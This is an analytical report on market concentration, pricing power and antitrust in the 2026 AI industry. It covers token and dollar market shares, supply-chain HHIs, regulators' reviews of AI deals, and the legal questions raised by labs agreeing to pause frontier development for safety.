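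MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Menlo estimates that companies pay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined $122.7 billion a year. The two totals cover slightly different products, so the comparison is rough, but it makes it plausible that Anthropic receives around half of the money.

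### Counting tokens or counting dollars

Other data suggest a fragmented market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an HHI of 1,149 for AI models, less than a third of the figure based on Menlo's shares. The calculation uses each supplier's share of the tokens on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026, when the largest supplier had 19%.

The two figures differ in what they count and in whose purchases they cover. Data from Vercel, which runs a similar service called AI Gateway, help to separate these effects because they include both tokens and dollars. In July 2026, Anthropic processed 29.8% of the gateway's tokens but received 65.1% of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). DeepSeek had about a quarter of the tokens, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. From these shares one can work out approximate HHIs for the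 same customers in the same month:

| Customers | Unit | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | Tokens | 19% | 1,149 |
| AI Gateway, July 2026 (Vercel) | Tokens | 29.8% | About 1,800 to 2,000 |
| AI Gateway, July 2026 (Vercel) | Dollars | 65.1% | At least 4,238 |
| Companies' API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Dollars | 55% | About 4,070 to 4,090 |

On Vercel's AI Gateway, measuring market share in dollars instead of tokens more than doubles the HHI and brings it close to the figure from Menlo's survey. Most of the gap between Akimitsu and Menlo therefore seems to come from the difference in units. Vercel values every token at its list price, so large discounts would change the result somewhat.

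The unit matters so much because prices differ so much. On Menlo's figures, as 观察者网 reports them, companies pay an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Open models process 19% of the tokens, so their share of the money should be:

(19 × $0.13) / (19 × $0.13 + 81 × $0.70) ≈ 4%

This matches the 4% that Menlo reports.

Measured market share also depends on which customers are counted. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's token use. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's customers are probably heavy users who shop around to save money. Such users have the most reason to try a cheap open model, which may explain why open models have over two-thirds of the tokens on OpenRouter but less than a fifth in Menlo's survey.

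Token shares show how much work customers already give to alternatives, and so where they might go if a leading lab raised its prices. Dollar shares show which firms earn the money to build the next model, and how much customers will pay to avoid the alternatives.

Token shares can mislead if cheap and expensive models do different jobs. A company that uses DeepSeek to translate product reviews may not trust it to rewrite its payment software. Vercel even says that DeepSeek and Anthropic's Opus "were never competing". If so, they belong to separate markets, and the one for difficult work is more concentrated than either average suggests. Anthropic received over 80% of what AI Gateway's customers spent on coding agents, and that share alone gives an HHI of more than 6,400.

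### Chips and cloud computing

Akimitsu also calculates the HHI for other layers of the supply chain, mostly from market shares in 2025.

| Layer | Leading suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Top three: 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Top three: 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm: about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML: 100% | About 10,000 |

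Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data quickly. Packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit, and lithography machines print the circuits.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among models and clouds and rises steeply towards the physical inputs. The pattern is less clear if one measures models' market shares in dollars, as one would for most products. With Menlo's shares, the model market is about as concentrated as the memory market, and cloud computing is the least concentrated layer in the table. Cloud figures also vary, and the OECD cites a share of 74% for the three largest providers in 2023, which would make that market considerably more concentrated than in the table.

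Akimitsu estimates that one supplier, evidently Nvidia, has about 86% of the market for AI processors. A share of 86% implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 7,396. The OECD estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023. Because the two estimates cover slightly different products, the difference between them is only weak evidence that Nvidia's share has fallen.

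A high HHI can be dangerous because a dominant supplier could raise prices or cut off supply, and Akimitsu separates these two dangers with a simple rule. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. Gallium, a metal, is a tiny part of a chip's cost. If it made up 0.1%, doubling its price would add only 0.1% to the cost, but a chipmaker that could not get any might have to stop production. China, which produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

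Unlike gallium, Nvidia's processors make up much of the cost of a data centre. If their share were half, a 20% rise in their price would make the data centre 10% more expensive. Nvidia can therefore gain a lot by charging more, while a gallium producer has more influence from threatening to withhold supply.

### Can the leading labs charge more?

The price businesses paid for AI peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026, according to Ramp's data. By September it had fallen 41% to $0.68 (Fortune, 2026), and Kharazian finds a further fall of 21% in a single month that autumn. On Vercel's gateway, the average price rose almost 20% in May, stayed level in June and fell 13.6% in July.

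The average price can change without any seller changing its prices, because customers may switch to more or less expensive models. Vercel calculates that the July price would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models, so it fell mainly because they chose cheaper ones. The average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level because most of the company's extra volume went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest model in the GPT-5 family.

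Customers can therefore spend less if they want to, but the leading lab could still charge much more than its competitors. In July, an Anthropic token cost 4.4 times the average of all other labs' tokens, up from 3.4 times in June, and Anthropic kept about two-thirds of the spending. Some of that difference in price presumably reflects the higher cost of running large models. But Anthropic would struggle to keep such a premium if its customers could easily get the same work done elsewhere.

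Pricing also points to some market power. Demirer and colleagues found that developers of closed models usually kept the launch price for a model's whole life and often charged the same for its successor. In a given week, prices changed for only 0.9% of closed-model use, compared with 10.5% of open-model use. Many companies can host the same open model and must compete on price, while the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it.

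Even hosts of the same model seem to have some freedom to raise prices. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that raised its price by 10% lost only a little more than 10% of its use in the short run. We would expect a much larger loss if hosts offered identical services, but they differ in speed and reliability, and customers may need more than a few days to notice a better offer. The estimate is preliminary because it does not fully separate the effect of price from other influences on demand.

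The largest AI labs faced stronger competition over the summer. From April to June, open models handled many of the tokens on AI Gateway but received less than 4% of spending. Their share of spending reached 8.6% in July, almost entirely because of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, two Chinese models built for long tasks. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these as for DeepSeek's models, so they were not chosen merely for being the cheapest. The four largest labs' share of spending fell to 89%, after seven months at or above 93%. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open models had 14% of spending and 56% of tokens by August.

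The leading labs may have responded with price cuts. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch article, says OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6 and Anthropic made Opus 5.5 cheaper. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put further pressure on both companies. Yet their most expensive models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Astra, accounted for 69.5% of Ramp customers' spending in October, slightly more than in September.

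### What Anthropic's profits show

If Anthropic had strong pricing power, one might expect it to make large profits. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for a stock market listing, that it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third. Without the $5 billion it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion, or 26% of revenue. But it could hardly have served its customers and developed new models without enough compute.

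Operating profit is a poor test of market power for AI labs. It is calculated after subtracting the cost of research and of training future models, so a lab could charge customers several times what it costs to serve them and still report a loss. A better test would be the lab's margin over the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's loss does show that a leading lab's income can pass quickly to the suppliers of chips and data centres. The company has committed to buying $895.4 billion of compute.

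Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes a more favourable view of the company's finances, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He also notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in such filings, but the warning still suggests that Anthropic does not consider its position secure.

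### How easily customers switch

Customers of a router can switch models by changing one line of code, and many do. Among the teams that used Vercel's AI Gateway heavily in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use to different models. Vercel also finds that 81% of July's tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that by November, a model's half-life on Vercel was six weeks.

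Customers can switch models often while staying with the same company. Demirer and colleagues found that a new version of Anthropic's Sonnet model drew use mainly from older versions of Sonnet and barely affected use of other developers' models.

Google's experience is better evidence that a supplier can lose its customers. Its share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. A three-week ban on Anthropic's model Fable 5, caused by export controls, offers another test. The model's daily volume recovered almost completely when it returned on 1 July, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month had never used it before.

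Established companies seem less likely to switch models. In the Azure data, over half of firms used only one model in any given month, although the share using several rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most firms with several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting. A company that has tested a second model can switch faster in an emergency, but it has not yet shown that it would switch because of a price rise. The data end in mid-2025, before the cheaper rivals of 2026 arrived.

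Agents could make it harder to switch labs, because a company that builds its work around one lab's tools would have to replace those tools as well as the model. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for coordinating agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore receive the most money for its models while more companies build their systems on its competitors' tools, which would make it easier for Anthropic's customers to leave.

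## What have competition authorities and courts done?

In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Department of Justice, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission published the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They warned that a few companies could exploit their control of chips, compute, data and expertise. Companies that already dominate digital markets could extend their power into AI, for instance by controlling the apps people use to reach it. Partnerships and investments could also let large companies weaken or absorb their challengers. The G7 countries' competition authorities raised similar concerns that October.

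The statement promised action before any harm became irreversible, but it gave nobody new powers. Most of the related work has been market studies and reviews of individual deals.

| Authority | Date | Concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTC, under Lina Khan | January 2024 to January 2025 | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic | A staff report on the risks, which ordered no changes |
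| UK CMA | September 2023 to April 2024 | Competition in foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products | Two reports, which counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies |
| UK CMA | May 2024 to March 2025 | Microsoft's deals with Mistral, Inflection and OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic | Cleared the Inflection deal and found that it could not review the other four |
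| European Commission | 2024 | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai | Found that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, and approved the Run:ai purchase without conditions |
| European Commission | December 2025 | Meta's limits on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp, and Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI | Opened two formal investigations |
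| French competition authority | September 2023 onwards | Nvidia's conduct in the market for graphics processors | Raided Nvidia's French offices |
| French competition authority | June 2024 | Barriers to entry in generative AI, including dependence on Nvidia's software | An opinion with ten recommendations |

The FTC's report describes how partnerships can tie AI labs to the cloud companies that invest in them. The cloud companies received shares of the labs' revenue and some say in the labs' decisions, and the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. This leaves a lab with less money to spend with other suppliers, and its partner may learn about its technology and plans.

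The CMA could not review the four partnerships, so it never decided whether they harmed competition. UK law lets it investigate a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the deal meets a test of size or market share. Google had not gained such influence over Anthropic, and Amazon's deal with Anthropic met neither the size test nor the share test. The CMA thought Microsoft might have had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but found that it had not since moved to full control. Microsoft later agreed in negotiations, without an order from any authority, to give up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

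The French opinion discusses Nvidia's CUDA software, which is further up the supply chain. Developers have written much of the world's AI code for CUDA, and they have to adapt it before it can run on another company's chips. A rival can therefore offer a cheaper chip and still fail to win customers. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the French authority was preparing charges against Nvidia.

### Hiring a company without buying it

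Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection shows how a company can get most of what a merger would give it without a conventional purchase. In the United States, companies generally have to notify the authorities before buying shares or assets worth more than a set amount ($119.5 million in 2024). Hiring people does not count as buying assets, and normally neither does taking a non-exclusive licence. Microsoft could therefore hire Inflection's team and license its technology while Inflection remained a separate company. The US authorities can still challenge a deal that requires no notification, but they first have to learn about it some other way.

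In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger under UK law, because the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few UK users and the company was not a strong competitor.

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an ordinary EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine it anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

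Under the CMA's approach, companies cannot always avoid review by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying its shares. The approach does less to protect future competition, because a promising start-up often has few customers when a larger company hires its team. An authority that clears deals because the target has a small market share may therefore overlook a potential competitor. Blocking such deals also has drawbacks, since some start-ups would fail anyway and investors may be less willing to fund new ones that they cannot later sell.

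### Google and its new competitors

A US court has treated generative AI as a source of new competition. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

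Mehta thought that companies such as OpenAI were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. They had money and capable technology, and people were already asking chatbots questions that they might once have typed into Google. He therefore preferred to help these competitors rather than break Google up. His remedies were:

- Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini app.
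- It must share parts of its search index, and some data on how people use its results, with qualified competitors.
- It must sell search results to those competitors for a limited period while they build their own systems.
- It may keep Chrome and continue to pay for default placement. In December 2025, Mehta limited such default contracts to one year.

Including Gemini matters because Google could otherwise have used the same kind of contract to win the market for AI assistants. The data may also help AI companies that want to search the web for their users. But default placement still favours the companies that can pay most for it, and Google can pay more than almost any other company.

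Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and the states appealed the following month. Mehta's reasoning for mild remedies depends on a forecast that AI companies will take many of Google's users. If Google instead uses its browser and phones to make Gemini the leading assistant, his remedies will have left the main source of its power in place.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that the price is $12.93 billion and that the site hosts more than three million models and is used by 18 million developers. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

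The deal would give Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, control over the site where many developers find models. Nvidia could use that control to foreclose rivals, for example by making models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's or Google's. It has promised to keep the site open and to support other chip and cloud suppliers. It also has a commercial reason to keep the site popular, since wider use of open models increases demand for chips. But Nvidia earns more when people run those models on its own chips, and its promises are voluntary, which makes them weaker than conditions an authority can enforce.

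The purchase also shows a weakness in rules that decide which mergers to review by looking at the companies' sales. A deal normally falls under EU merger review only if at least two of the companies each have sales of more than €100 million in the EU, along with other conditions. A website that offers most of its services free can be essential to developers and still fall below that figure. Authorities have some ways around this:

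- US notification rules look mainly at the value of a deal, so a $12.93 billion purchase is easily large enough.
- Since January 2025, the CMA can review a deal if one company has at least a third of a UK market and UK sales above £350 million, even if the other sells very little there.
- Some EU countries can call in small deals and refer them to the Commission. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, and Nvidia then challenged the referral in court.

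The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). 方 reports that, as of 29 October, the department had not announced a "second request", the demand for detailed information that begins an in-depth merger review.

鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also examining Nvidia's acquisitions of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers, and its deal to license technology and hire engineers from the chip start-up Groq. The officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, Nvidia would be using its power over one product to gain sales of others, but an investigation does not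 show that it has done so.

### What changed under Trump

The investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. The Justice Department kept pursuing its search case against Google, filed in 2020 during Trump's first term, and still asked for the sale of Chrome. In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept the merger guidelines that Khan and the Justice Department had written in 2023.

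The administration's priorities changed. In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped its earlier demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In his AI Action Plan, published that July, Trump told the FTC to check whether investigations begun under Biden relied on legal theories that unduly burdened AI innovation. In August, he revoked Biden's 2021 order directing the whole government to promote competition. In October 2026, according to 鲍, the Justice Department declined to discuss the Nvidia investigation with reporters but said it would keep prioritising the development of superintelligence.

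An administration that wants American AI companies to grow quickly can still object when one of them excludes the others, but it seems less willing to restrict partnerships or large companies before it can show specific harm.

### Should governments separate the layers?

The Open Markets Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against monopolies, wants governments to act earlier. In reports published in 2023 and 2024, it argued that the largest technology companies were extending their existing power into AI, and that governments should consider separating cloud computing from their other businesses, a remedy called structural separation. A cloud company that also sells models has a reason to give its own models the best chips, or to learn from the data of the labs that rent its servers. Barring it from owning models would remove that reason.

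This approach has an old precedent. In 1906, the US Congress barred railroads from transporting most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad that owned coal mines could charge other mines more or leave them without wagons. The alternative is to let the company own both businesses but forbid it to discriminate. This is less drastic but harder to enforce, since an outsider may not be able to tell whether a lab is waiting for chips because they are scarce or because the cloud company is favoring its own model.

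Opponents argue that early intervention would reduce investment and the number of new companies entering the market. Amazon and Google helped finance Anthropic, and Microsoft helped finance OpenAI. A rule against such stakes in 2019 might have left Google with fewer strong competitors. Splitting up an integrated company can also raise prices if each part adds its own markup. Suppose a service costs an integrated company $10 to supply, and the company sells it for $12. If the company must split in two and each half adds 20%, the price becomes $10 × 1.2 × 1.2 = $14.40.

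That example assumes that both halves can add a markup. If separation brings enough competition to the cloud, its markup may shrink and the price may fall. The objection about investment is strongest for new partnerships that give a challenger money and compute. It is weaker for exclusive contracts and purchases of established competitors, which an authority can restrict without forbidding all investment.

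### Rivals who agree to slow down

Competition law can also conflict with AI safety. Each lab may want more time to test its models but fear losing customers if it waits alone. The labs could solve this by all agreeing to wait, but such an agreement may be illegal.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause by AI labs risks being illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

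The concern is reasonable, because labs can profit from agreeing to a pause. Suppose that four labs each spend $5 billion on a new model every six months, and that each earns $20 billion a year after the cost of serving its customers. Each lab's annual profit is $20 billion − $10 billion = $10 billion. If all four agree to release only one model a year, and none of them loses customers, each lab's profit rises to $20 billion − $5 billion = $15 billion. Customers pay the same and get new models half as often. The labs would have this financial reason to agree even if the models were perfectly safe.

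Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each decides on its own whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement but still works like one. A formal pact carries the most risk. The monitoring and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement.

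A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because a catastrophe would hurt many people who had never bought the labs' products. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

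This problem became practical in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that companies needed more time to make it safe. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
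2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

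Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will need more than similar statements, because the Supreme Court requires facts that suggest an actual agreement. Altman's remark could also mean that OpenAI would slow down on its own, which is legal.

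### An exemption for safety

Two months before Amodei's essay, a bipartisan pair of lawmakers in each chamber of Congress introduced a bill to protect some of this cooperation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways that make those dangers substantially more likely.

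The bill would allow companies to share information about these risks. It would also let them jointly delay developing or releasing AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce a listed risk. The department could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove this, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall risk.

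Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, argues that legal uncertainty already prevents useful cooperation. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. New guidelines would help, but they would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress faced a similar problem with cybersecurity, and in 2015 it passed an exemption for companies that share information about threats.

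The essay's main example is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Antitrust concerns have kept members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, from even discussing how to counter it together. A White House official has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. If so, joint action against distillation could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. It could also protect the leading labs' income, since Kimi K3 was one of the two Chinese models that took spending from them in July 2026. A court would find it hard to separate these two purposes.

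Just Security considers abuse of the exemption highly unlikely, but the bill leaves some gaps. Companies would have to give notice of a delay but would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might not know about an agreement. The bill also states that sharing information does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it does not repeat this for agreed delays. The requirement that delays be solely for safety should rule out most such schemes, but a clearer ban would not burden honest companies.

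Senators tried to add a narrow AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

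Hanley and Rao (2026) are equally suspicious. In their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the demand for an exemption "a ruse". Hanley helped write the Open Markets Institute's 2024 report, so the criticism comes from people who already want to limit these companies' power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition is pushing labs to take risks but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down.

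A pause would tend to preserve the leader's position, so it matters who decides when one starts, whom it covers and when it ends. Under the bill, the companies would decide first and the government could object afterwards.

A law requiring labs to stop at specified danger levels would put the government in charge and, as Felstead notes, largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation to require risk assessments and audits and to limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such rules could still burden smaller labs most, but those labs could at least read them and challenge them in public.
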